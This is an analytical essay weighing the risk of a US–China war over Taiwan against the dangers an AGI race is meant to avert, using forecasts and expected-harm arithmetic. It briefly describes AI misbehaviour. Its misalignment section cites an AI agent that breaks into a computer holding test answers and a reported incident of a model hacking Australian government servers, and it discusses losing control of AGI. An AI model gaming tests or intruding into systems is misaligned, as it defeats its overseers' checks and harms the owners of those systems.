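# Weighing the cost of a war over Taiwan against the dangers an AGI race is meant to avert

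## Taiwan, advanced chips and the race to AGI

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and both governments treat it as a source of military and economic power. Many politicians in Washington believe the United States must be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds the most competent humans in nearly all cognitive work. Critics answer that rushing towards AGI makes both a war with China and an AI that nobody can control more likely. The most obvious place for such a war to start is Taiwan, which China claims and the United States arms. Taiwan also makes nearly all of the chips that run the leading AI models, so the debate over AI policy now also involves the long-standing dispute over the island.

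### Taiwan's status and US policy

Taiwan has had its own government since 1949, when the government of the Republic of China lost the Chinese civil war and retreated there from the mainland. The winners founded the People's Republic of China, which claims Taiwan but has never controlled it (Congressional Research Service, 2026). China's leaders say they would prefer to unify with the island peacefully, but insist on a right to use force. Taiwan has most of the attributes of a country, though few other states recognize it as one. According to *Averting War* (2026), a University of Washington report, it governs about 23 million people, issues its own passports, keeps a professional military and runs an independent foreign policy.

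The United States withdrew its recognition of the government in Taipei in 1979. It also ended a defence treaty that had been in force since 1955, promised to withdraw its troops from the island, and declared that it "acknowledges the Chinese position" that there is one China and Taiwan is part of it, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026). Acknowledging a position means only noting that someone holds it. In 1982 President Reagan told Taipei, in what became known as the Six Assurances, that the United States had not agreed to take any position on Taiwan's sovereignty or to consult Beijing before selling arms to the island. The two sides conduct relations through the American Institute in Taiwan, which is formally a nonprofit corporation. The August edition of *Taiwan* (2026) explains that the institute's Taipei office does much of the work of an embassy.

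The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 directs the United States to supply Taiwan with the means of self-defence but does not commit it to fight. US presidents have mostly declined to say whether they would send forces if China attacked, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. Its defenders think this uncertainty discourages China from attacking, because the United States might intervene, and Taiwan from declaring independence, because the United States might not help if that provoked an attack. A Chinese attack on Taiwan would therefore not automatically start a war between the United States and China. The American president would have to decide whether to fight, and no treaty settles that decision in advance.

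How much of this policy survives under President Trump is disputed. In January 2026 Congress informally cleared a roughly $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, but by November the White House had still not sent the formal notification. That month the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan*, by Bonnie Glaser and Noah Munk, counted the hold as the fourth major disruption of arms sales in 21 years. The administration says that US forces need the munitions for the war with Iran. Trump has called the sales a "very good negotiating chip" and said that he has discussed them in great detail with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, which is hard to reconcile with the Six Assurances. Jacques deLisle, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026), calls the result "unstrategic ambiguity" but advises against reading a major change of policy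 into passing events.

### Blockade and invasion

In an invasion, Chinese forces would bombard Taiwan's defences, carry troops across a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and try to take the capital. In a blockade, Chinese ships and aircraft would stop traffic to and from the island. Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel, so within weeks or months its leaders might have to choose between hardship and a settlement, perhaps without any Chinese troops landing. In a milder variant, which analysts call a quarantine, the Chinese coast guard would inspect merchant ships or turn them back in the name of law enforcement.

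If China invaded Taiwan, a US president would have to decide quickly whether to intervene, since the island might fall before help arrived. A blockade would allow more time, but breaking it could mean sending American warships through a Chinese cordon and risking a firefight. Either attack would interrupt chip exports. An invasion would probably also wreck the factories, while a blockade might leave them standing but short of power and materials.

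### Why the chips come from Taiwan

Advanced AI chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many simple calculations at once, as training and running a large AI model requires. American firms, above all Nvidia, design them, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates their manufacture. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (August 2025) wrote in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that Taiwan makes "virtually all" of the advanced chips behind the world's leading AI models. A handful of other companies can make chips of that class, but at the time only TSMC was doing so at the scale and precision that the leading models need.

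The dependence on Taiwan extends beyond chip fabrication to packaging and servers. Packaging joins a processor to its memory and connects it to the rest of the machine. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin platform draws on 150 supply chain partners in Taiwan, according to Sherry Hsiao's September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. AMD, Nvidia's rival, relies on several Taiwanese firms for its Helios system. OpenAI also turned to TSMC to make the chip it designed with Broadcom.

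US governments have pushed to bring this work home. TSMC began producing 4-nanometre chips in Arizona in 2025, including those in Nvidia's GPUs, and has committed more than $100 billion to expansion in the United States. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point out that until Arizona has its own advanced packaging, its chips must travel back to Taiwan before they can go to an American customer. They thought meaningful independence from Taiwan was unlikely before 2030. Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of the chipmaking business by the end of his term in 2029. Hsiao doubts that the factories will come soon enough to matter for the AI competition, because the models are improving so fast and Arizona is so short of labour and water.

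US export controls have weakened the argument that this concentration protects Taiwan. For years many people believed the island was safe behind a "silicon shield", because China needed its chips too and would be hurt by an attack. But a country that cannot buy the best Taiwanese chips loses less when the factories stop, and if it is behind in AI it may even gain, because its rival loses more. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that this could tempt Chinese leaders to act before the Arizona plants reduce the harm to the United States, though they insist that politics will weigh more heavily than chips in any decision about Taiwan.

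Hsiao is more sceptical that chips influence Beijing's decisions at all. She reports that Chinese regulators are considering a proposal to stop local companies from using foreign chipmakers such as TSMC, which would be an odd step for a government that meant to capture TSMC. This is a good argument against the idea that China wants to seize the factories, but a weaker one against the worry that it might want to deny them to the Americans. If China learned to do without Taiwanese chips, it could cut off the supply with even less harm to itself.

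### AGI, racing and restraint

AGI, as defined at the start, is a demanding standard. An AI would meet it if it could run a drug company's research as well as the company's best scientists, and then do the same for a law firm's cases or an army's planning, but not if it could only write excellent software. Many writers use the term more loosely, for systems that match human intelligence across some range of tasks, which is one reason forecasts of its arrival differ so much.

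A country is *racing* if its AI policy aims mainly to reach AGI quickly and before its rivals, and it slows those rivals where it can. A government does both when it makes giant data centres easier to build at home and refuses to sell its rival the chips such centres need. *Restraint* means accepting a slower pace or limits on one's own AI programme, alone or by agreement, to reduce risk, such as a rule that no company may train a more powerful model until inspectors have passed the previous one, even if the wait shortens the national lead by three months. Both terms describe a country's policy, whatever its position, so a country could hold a lead for years under a cautious policy or race from far behind.

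A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all other powers. Suppose AI enabled one state to locate all its rivals' missile submarines and disable their command networks in an afternoon. Their nuclear weapons would no longer deter it, and it could dictate terms to them. David Sacks, whom Trump made his "AI czar", had something like this in mind when he said that neither the United States nor China could risk the other developing a "decisive advantage" in AI.

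*Misalignment* occurs when an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. If developers reward an AI agent for passing tests, it may learn to break into the computer that holds the answers, because that also lets it pass. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but it might be impossible to correct in one that can outwit its supervisors. Misalignment could also affect the risk of war directly. In September 2026, while Xi was visiting Washington, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Cory Alpert, in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), took the incident as a sign that hostile acts could occur without any political decision to commit them.

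### Where things stood in December 2026

The strongest public models were American. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. China's best models were not far behind, and they were open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run them. One of them, Kimi K3, alarmed both Washington and Wall Street when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released it in July. The Council on Foreign Relations article reports a general view that the American lead was months, not years, though nobody could measure it well. Chinese firms were also accused of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. To the extent that the accusations are true, faster American progress also helps China.

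The American advantage in computing power was easier to see. The Biden administration had cut China off from advanced chips and the tools for making them, and in 2025 a shortage of computing power forced DeepSeek, one of the best Chinese laboratories, to delay a model. The Trump administration relaxed some of these controls and later added others. Chinese companies had still been able to use chips they could not import by using data centres abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies.

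That same day, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year after Beijing in May and Washington in September. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they expected to meet again in Miami in December. The earlier meetings had produced a $30 billion framework for cutting tariffs and a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027.

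The September meeting produced the most on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's list of results, includes a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel through which the two governments can contact each other about AI incidents. The White House announced both, using Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that it was unclear what sort of incident would justify using the channel or what either government would have to tell the other. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* saw no breakthrough in any of this but thought the new working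 groups might keep disputes from escalating.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called in Shenzhen for coordination to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. The two governments have agreed to talk about accidents, but nothing they published in 2026 limits what either may build.

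The meetings also left Taiwan unresolved, as ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) noted of the September one. In May Xi had warned of conflict if Washington mishandled the question, and the White House fact sheet on that visit did not mention Taiwan, according to The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump’s China visit highlights trade deals*. In September he urged Trump to "oppose" Taiwanese independence. The United States has long said that it does not "support" independence, but opposing it would put Washington on Beijing's side of the question. Xinhua's own report from Shenzhen has Trump using the old wording, so it seems that Xi did not get the change he wanted.

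Recent figures on Chinese military activity around Taiwan are mixed. Taiwan's defence ministry counted 294 flights by Chinese military aircraft in November, the most in any month of 2026, and 49 aircraft on 2 November, the most on any day. Yet *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) shows that the month's total was 27% below that of November 2025 and 30% below that of November 2024. The ministry counted no flights on 28 November, when Taiwan held local elections. In *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, Yang (2026) judged that a naval build-up in the Western Pacific in October and November was more likely to be several overlapping operations than one coordinated exercise.

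China halved its air missions near Taiwan in the first half of 2026 and sent more coast guard patrols instead, according to Zhang (2026), in *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low*. The drop in flights therefore need not mean less pressure. By the end of November, Taiwan had recorded 72 coast guard incursions that year, and November's included what Connell describes as law-enforcement patrols east of the island. In its annual review of the Chinese threat, Taipei described a tightening grip on both air and sea, as The Straits Times reported in August in *Taiwan says 'unpredictable' China strengthens air and sea control nearby* (2026). Coast guard patrols like these are good practice for a quarantine, though none of this activity looks like preparation for an imminent invasion.

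### The dispute

Supporters of a US race to AGI fear that China will otherwise get there first, gain a decisive strategic advantage, and impose its will on other countries, perhaps permanently. They add that American restraint would change who gets AGI first but would not prevent it. Critics reply that racing is also dangerous. Chinese leaders who believe they are about to fall behind permanently may move against Taiwan while American AI still depends on it, starting a war that could kill a great many people and might turn nuclear. Racing also gives laboratories less time to find out whether their systems can be trusted, and a misaligned AGI would threaten both Americans and Chinese, whichever country built it.

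## What exactly is being compared

Showing that racing is dangerous does not show that it is a mistake, because restraint is dangerous too. The case against racing has four premises:

1. Racing raises the probability of a war between the United States and China.
2. Racing raises the probability of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AGI.
3. Racing lowers the probability of Chinese dominance through AGI.
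4. The added harm from war and misalignment outweighs the harm that racing averts by making Chinese dominance less likely.

Critics who grant that racing makes Chinese dominance less likely have to weigh that benefit against the harms. Racing is worse than restraint when

> (added probability of war × loss in war) + (added probability of a misalignment catastrophe × its loss) > reduction in the probability of Chinese dominance × its loss

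The added probability of war is the chance of a US–China war if the United States races, minus the chance if it holds back. The loss in war is how bad such a war would be on average, across possibilities ranging from a short naval clash to a nuclear exchange. The added probability of a misalignment catastrophe is calculated the same way as that of war, and it has to include catastrophes caused by Chinese systems as well as American ones, since an American race might also make Chinese laboratories less careful. The reduction in the probability of Chinese dominance is the chance if the United States holds back, minus the chance if it races. All the losses must be in the same unit. Deaths can measure most of the harm in a war, but lost freedom needs converting into life-equivalents, the number of deaths one would consider equally bad.

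The loss from Chinese dominance also depends on what would happen instead. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) warns that the few people controlling an all-powerful American AI could dominate the rest of the United States as easily as they could dominate China. If an American victory led to dictatorship at home, averting Chinese dominance would be worth much less.

The formula also treats a war as equally bad whether or not the United States has been racing, although both sides might fight harder if they thought the future of AI depended on the result. It omits the benefits of getting AGI sooner, such as earlier cures for diseases, which count in favour of racing. Finally, it treats the three harms as independent, although one could make another more likely.

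### Added and total probability

A war over Taiwan could happen without a race to AGI. Lawfare describes several causes that have little to do with AI: the Taiwanese public increasingly rejects unification, China's military build-up has shifted the balance across the strait, and political dysfunction in Washington has raised doubts about whether the United States would fight. Xi has also ordered his forces to be ready to invade by 2027. Restraint in AI policy would remove none of these causes, so the case against racing should count only the expected harm that racing adds, not the whole expected harm of a Taiwan war.

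The invented numbers below show how much this matters. Losses are in deaths or life-equivalents.

| Harm | Chance under restraint | Chance under racing | Loss if it happens | Effect of racing on expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 10% | 12% | 5 million | +100,000 |
| Misalignment catastrophe | 4% | 5% | 30 million | +300,000 |
| Chinese dominance | 8% | 5% | 10 million | −300,000 |

Misalignment aside, racing raises the expected harm from war by 100,000 and lowers the expected harm from Chinese dominance by 300,000, so it is the better policy. The expected harm from war would be 500,000 even under restraint. A critic who multiplies the full 12% chance of war by 5 million and attributes all 600,000 to racing would wrongly conclude that restraint is better.

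Once misalignment is counted again, racing does more harm than good, by 400,000 to 300,000. An advocate of racing can make the same mistake. He multiplies the full 8% chance of Chinese dominance by 10 million and concludes that racing averts a harm of 800,000, twice the harm it does. Yet racing leaves a 5% chance of Chinese dominance, because China might win the race, steal the winning model or catch up later. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* challenges advocates on this last possibility, asking what the United States would have gained by reaching AGI a year or two early if it then stood by while China caught up. Unless it used that time to secure its position, it would only have delayed the danger.

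The two mistakes do not cancel out. Someone who makes both, counting all the war and misalignment risk against racing and all the Chinese danger in its favour, gets 2.1 million against 0.8 million, a gap of 1.3 million, when the true gap is 100,000. Comparing totals is legitimate if they include all three harms under each policy. The totals are then 2.6 million under racing and 2.5 million under restraint, the same 100,000 gap.

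### The triple risk

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race towards superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers: losing to China, triggering a war, and losing control of the AI. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human, and they think it might follow soon after AGI.

On losing, they note that a race has at most one winner, which may not be the United States. On war, they argue that racing would encourage armies to automate their decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones, and would leave each government unsure of its rival's strength and afraid of falling behind. This would worsen tension over Taiwan and make a crisis there more likely to end in fighting. They are less sure that either country would deliberately attack the other's AI programme, since both have nuclear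 weapons and most leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. On control, they point out that AGI is quicker and easier to build without regard for safety, so the least careful developer may well finish first. They think this danger could be far worse than the others, because it could end in human extinction.

Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and fear that American talk of a race could prompt it to start. They want the United States to prioritise safety research, working with China if possible and alone if not, and to share the results. No country gains when a rival loses control of its AI, and the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons for much the same reason.

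They count a Chinese victory among the dangers of racing, while in the formula it is the danger that racing averts. Both could be right. If an American race provoked a Chinese one that would not otherwise have happened, it might make Chinese dominance more likely. Racing would then be worse on all three counts, and there would be no trade-off to weigh. But the possibility that the United States would lose a race does not establish this, since it might also fall behind if it held back. Whether racing makes Chinese dominance more likely depends on how Beijing would respond.

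People also disagree about whether racing makes war more likely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes arguments on both sides. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments do not know how far their rivals have got and may miscalculate. A faster race would shorten that period, provided each side could see roughly what the other was doing. Miles Brundage replies that speed is itself dangerous, because companies and countries in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. Kreps expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicts that AI will do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If his forecast is closer, a faster race could not shorten her dangerous period by much. It would also be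 hard for each side to see what the other was doing, because rivals trying to slow each other down have good reason to hide their progress.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that racing could even reduce the risk of misalignment, because a country with a large lead can use some of it to work on safety, which it could not do in a close race. Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes a government willing to use its lead this way, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. The argument also assumes that China would not attack before the lead became decisive. Aschenbrenner's plan calls for a race followed by restraint, and restraint would be hard if everyone had learned during the race that speed matters most.

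### The assumptions behind racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the wish to race. Advocates assume that AGI is feasible soon; if it were fifty years away, there would be little hurry. They also assume that a country that controls AGI while its competitors do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that their own country's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets this advantage. Finally, they assume that a rival is already racing or probably will.

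These assumptions raise the expected harm from Chinese dominance, but they also raise the expected harm from war and misalignment. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would let its first owner disarm every other country, rivals have a strong reason to attack before it is finished. An AI able to defeat any army would also be especially dangerous to lose control of. An advocate who assumes a decisive advantage when estimating the danger from China must therefore assume it when estimating the risks of war and misalignment too.

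Sceptics about decisive advantage must also apply their doubts to both the risk of Chinese dominance and the risk of war, but those doubts may not lower both equally. In the RAND and Perry World House collection in which Kreps and Brundage disagree, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to give anyone a reliable way to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons. If so, Chinese dominance is less likely than advocates fear. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, even if they are wrong. A Chinese government that wrongly expected an American AI to disarm it might still start a war, although China could dominate the world only if the advantage were real.

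Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first accept all four assumptions and argue that racing is still against the national interest. They then question two of them, doubting that AGI would bring a decisive advantage and that other countries are racing. They take no position on whether a country should race if its rival were certain to do so regardless. This is a large exception, because if China raced regardless, many of the dangers of a race would exist anyway, and the United States would add only its own share by joining.

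### What counts as racing, and compared with what

Racing and restraint each cover a range of policies. Racing could mean light regulation and a few export controls, or the crash programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, that the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress in 2024. Restraint could mean a few extra weeks of testing or a worldwide ban. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* adds that a race may have no finish line, in which case a country could lose its lead at any time.

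Many policies combine elements of both. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should protect their large advantage in computing power. Its representative Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor in whether China caught up. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it has an interest in the matter. But someone could agree with Anthropic about chips and still want strict limits on American laboratories. Katzke and Futerman similarly think the United States can keep a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

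Every term in the formula is a difference between racing and a baseline policy, so changing the baseline changes every term. Governments face this problem whenever they evaluate a project. The British Treasury's *Green Book*, as quoted by Prospect, values an intervention "compared to continuing with business as usual". Business as usual in American AI policy is hard to classify. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that nobody was yet racing, because governments invested relatively little in the leading models and researchers still moved between countries. Rendall and colleagues take the loosened chip controls as a sign that Washington has not raced consistently. If present policy lies somewhere between racing and not racing, speeding up and slowing down are separate proposals, and an argument against one is not necessarily an argument for the other.

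A baseline should also be realistic. The Mercatus Center's *Baselines*, a guide to evaluating regulations, calls for sound evidence that the baseline describes what would happen without the policy. Critics of racing are tempted to compare it with an agreement that both countries keep, and advocates are tempted to compare it with the United States stopping while China continues.

The table gave Chinese dominance a chance of 8% under restraint and 5% under racing. Suppose that the 8% describes a United States that slows down alone, and that the chance would be only 3% if both countries slowed down under an agreement that inspectors could check. Racing then reduces the chance of Chinese dominance by three percentage points compared with slowing down alone, but increases it by two compared with the agreement. Washington can only try to get an agreement, however. If the attempt has a 40% chance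 of success and the United States would otherwise slow down alone, the chance of Chinese dominance is 6%, one point higher than under racing. An agreement would probably change the risks of war and misalignment too, so those would also need new estimates.

### Whose losses count

The verdict also depends on whose losses are counted. This choice is distinct from the choice of baseline, and OMB (2023), the White House budget office, listed the two separately when it asked reviewers to assess its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. An American government taking a purely national view would count the deaths of Taiwanese and Chinese people only so far as they affected Americans, whereas on a universal view every death counts the same. The choice also affects how bad Chinese dominance looks, because Americans would lose their independence, while people in China already live under its government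 and might lose much less.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue mainly about national self-interest, because the moral case for racing also requires an American victory to be much better for the world, not only for Americans. They think their objections defeat both cases. But counting everyone's interests increases the loss from permanent Chinese rule over other countries as well as the losses from war and misalignment, so it does not automatically favour restraint.

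Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the two views can lead to opposite decisions. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. If the United States holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or gain a decisive military advantage. A state that cares only about its own survival considers these outcomes equally bad, so it prefers the 10% risk to the 20% risk and goes ahead.

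For humanity as a whole, extinction is presumably worse than Chinese dominance, but the decision depends on how much worse. Suppose that loss of control would mean extinction and that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control if it built the system. Holding back then leaves a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance of Chinese dominance. Going ahead raises the chance of extinction by eight percentage points and eliminates the 18% chance of Chinese dominance. It is therefore the wrong choice for humanity if Chinese dominance is less than 8/18, or about 44%, as bad as extinction.

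## How likely a war is, and how much racing adds

Ideally, estimating how much racing adds to the probability of war would involve comparing two forecasts, one if the United States races and one if it holds back. Forecasters have published many estimates of the danger over Taiwan, but these reflect whatever AI policy the forecasters expect. The estimates also range from 10% to 70%, mostly because they measure different things.

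### Current forecasts

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' predictions. In mid-November 2025, its users gave a 10% chance that China would launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2028 (casens, 2022). A much smaller group of 90 forecasters gave a 40% chance of a full-scale blockade before 2030 and a 70% chance before 2035. Metaculus users also gave a 13% chance that China would control at least half of Taiwan before 2030.

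On Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens. Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*, a page that tracks the market, reports that a contract on a Chinese offensive by the end of 2027 cost 13 cents on 29 July 2026, which implies a 13% chance. The contract pays out if China tries to seize any inhabited island that Taiwan governs, so an attempt to seize Kinmen, which lies within sight of the Chinese coast, would count even if no Chinese soldier landed on Taiwan itself.

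Users of Manifold, where people bet with play money, were gloomier. Their market *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* stood at 35% in spring 2026.

These forecasts cover periods of different lengths, so the last column of the table gives each one as a yearly probability. Assuming the danger is the same every year, a probability P over T years is equivalent to a yearly probability of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

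| Forecast | Event | Date of forecast | Period ends | Probability | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Full-scale invasion | Nov 2025 | Start of 2028 | 10% | 5% |
| Polymarket | Offensive to take any inhabited territory | July 2026 | End of 2027 | 13% | 9% |
| Manifold | Full-scale invasion | Spring 2026 | Start of 2030 | 35% | 11% |
| Metaculus | Full-scale blockade | Nov 2025 | Start of 2030 | 40% | 12% |
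| Metaculus | Full-scale blockade | Nov 2025 | Start of 2035 | 70% | 12% |

The two blockade forecasts agree, but the invasion forecasts differ. Polymarket's figure is higher than Metaculus's partly because its contract covers more, but the price may also overstate what traders believe. Someone who thought the true chance was 5% could bet against an attack by paying 87 cents for a contract worth 95 cents on average. The expected return of about 9% over 17 months is hardly enough to attract the money that would push the price down. Manifold's market will settle by the Metaculus question, so both cover the same event. Manifold's users either expect most of the danger in 2028 and 2029 or are more pessimistic than Metaculus forecasters.

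Surveys of specialists produce the most alarming numbers, but these are shares of respondents, not probabilities of war. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, questioned 447 strategists and forecasters from 72 countries in late 2025 for *Global Foresight 2036*. Of these, 70% agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, as TaiwanPlus reported in *70% of Global Security Experts Expect Chinese Attack on Taiwan by 2036*. If every respondent had put the chance at 55%, all of them might have agreed. The Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2033* describes the survey's first edition, in which 70% also agreed, but only 12% strongly. The share who agreed then fell to 50% before rising again, so specialists are about as worried as they were when the survey began.

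In November 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations asked experts about 30 possible conflicts in the following year. One was a severe crisis over Taiwan, brought on by Chinese pressure and involving the United States, in the wording The News reproduces. The experts rated its chance at 50% or higher, according to the Council's *Five Takeaways From CFR’s 2026 Conflict Risk Assessment*. They gave the same rating to 28 of the 30 scenarios, which suggests they were expressing concern more than estimating frequencies. With less than a month of 2026 left, there have been three summits and much coast guard pressure, but nothing that clearly fits the survey's description.

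Averaging these figures would be a mistake. The Metaculus forecast for an invasion (10%), the Polymarket price (13%), the Council's rating (50%), the longer blockade forecast (70%) and the Atlantic Council's share (70%) have a mean of about 43%, but that number doesn't correspond to any event. None of the five is the probability of a war between the United States and China.

### The dispute over 2027

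China's People's Liberation Army turns 100 in 2027. American officials have long believed that Xi told the army to be able to take Taiwan by then, although China has never publicly confirmed the order. Admiral Philip Davidson, then the top US commander in the Indo-Pacific, warned of the threat to Taiwan in 2021. According to Fox News, people in Washington then began to call the years before 2027 the "Davidson window", and many people came to treat the date as a deadline for war.

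US intelligence agencies rejected that reading in their annual threat assessment, which the Director of National Intelligence released on 18 March 2026. They concluded that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timeline for unification. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026), the assessment also said that Chinese officials see an amphibious invasion as extremely challenging, with a high risk of failure. A few months earlier, the Pentagon had said that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027 (Army Times, 2026). The two statements are compatible because the Pentagon was describing what China's military would be able to do, while the intelligence agencies were describing what China's leaders planned to do.

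The Washington Times (2026) complained that the assessment minimised the Chinese threat, but US officials seem to have become more confident of it since. Reuters reported on 1 October that they considered an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely (*US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline*, The Straits Times, 2026). Xi's campaign against corruption had delayed the army's preparations, and Beijing wanted to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election would produce a friendlier government. If the Democratic Progressive Party, which champions Taiwan's separate identity, won a fourth consecutive term, China might look more seriously at force.

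The purges could make war less likely or more likely. They have left only two active members, one of them Xi, on the commission that runs the armed forces, and Hõbepappel (2026), in *Where There Is No Will*, thinks such a body is unlikely to launch an attack. But he also suggests that Xi may have dismissed his top general, Zhang Youxia, because Zhang thought an early attack wasn't feasible and preferred to be ready by 2035, in which case the purge removed an obstacle to war.

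In *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, Liu (2026) points to the building boom in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan, where a new airport is going up three kilometres from Kinmen. He thinks a government expecting war soon would not put so much money there. This is some evidence against an attack in the next year or two, but the airport could be finished and used for years before a war in the 2030s.

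The case against a 2027 invasion is therefore strong, but it does little to lower estimates for later years. Those years matter more to the argument about racing because many AI developers expect AGI around then. If tension rises in 2028, it will be hard to tell how much is due to AI and how much to the election.

### From an attack on Taiwan to a US–China war

Since a US president would have to choose whether to fight for Taiwan, the probability of a US–China war that starts with an invasion is

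> chance of invasion × chance that the United States intervenes if China invades × chance of sustained combat if it intervenes

Suppose there is a 10% chance of an invasion before 2030, a 60% chance that the United States would intervene, and a 90% chance that intervention would lead to sustained combat. The chance of a US–China war by this route is 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.90, or 5.4%. A blockade can also lead to war. If there is a 30% chance of a blockade without an invasion, a 20% chance that the United States would try to break it, and a 40% chance that the attempt would end in sustained combat, this adds 2.4 percentage points, for a total of about 8%. The chances of invasion and blockade roughly match the Metaculus forecasts, but the other numbers are only illustrative.

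Each probability in the chain has to assume that the previous step has happened. China is most likely to invade when it expects the United States to stay out, so a general estimate of American willingness to defend Taiwan would be the wrong figure for the chance of intervention. If Chinese leaders judge this well, the United States will be less likely to intervene in a war that actually occurs than it would be if China invaded in an average year. But China might begin an invasion by bombing American bases in the region, and a president would then find it very hard not to fight.

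Racing could affect every step of the chain, and not always in the same direction. Suppose it made the United States stronger, reducing the chance of invasion from 10% to 9%, but also made American leaders more determined to protect the chip factories, raising the chance of intervention from 60% to 70%. The chance of war through invasion would rise slightly, from 5.4% to 5.7%, even though an invasion had become less likely.

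### Why racing might make war more likely

The main argument is about preventive war, which a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger. A government that expects to be much weaker in five years may prefer to fight now, even if its rival promises to behave well, because nothing will force the rival to keep the promise once it is stronger. Racing could put China in this position. If American laboratories seemed close to an AI that would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, Chinese leaders might prefer a dangerous war to permanent subordination. Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state may feel it must strike first if it thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

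Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that to have a motive for preventive war, Chinese leaders would have to believe that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would then use it to threaten China's survival. The paper calls this last step "trampling". Doubt about any of the three claims weakens the motive, because their probabilities multiply. If Chinese leaders put the probabilities at 40%, 50% and 25%, each assuming the claims before it, they would see a 5% chance of being trampled, which may not be enough to justify attacking a nuclear power. At 80%, 80% and 60%, the chance would be 38%, and a preventive war might look much more attractive.

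Taiwan is a tempting place to carry out such an attack because the factories that supply the chips are concentrated there, close to the Chinese coast, and China already has other reasons for wanting to take the island. Destroying American AI directly would require hitting a very large number of sites on American soil. Wrecking the factories would not switch off the data centres that the United States had already built, so it would do much more to slow a race with several years left to run than to stop an AGI six months from completion.

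Export controls on chips are a further reason for concern because, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argued, they reduce what China would lose if Taiwan's factories stopped. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about AI and world politics, includes a similar assumption. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. The exercise shows that people who study the subject find the connection plausible, but it cannot show that the connection exists, because the moderator decided what effect the move would have.

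### Why the effect might be small or negative

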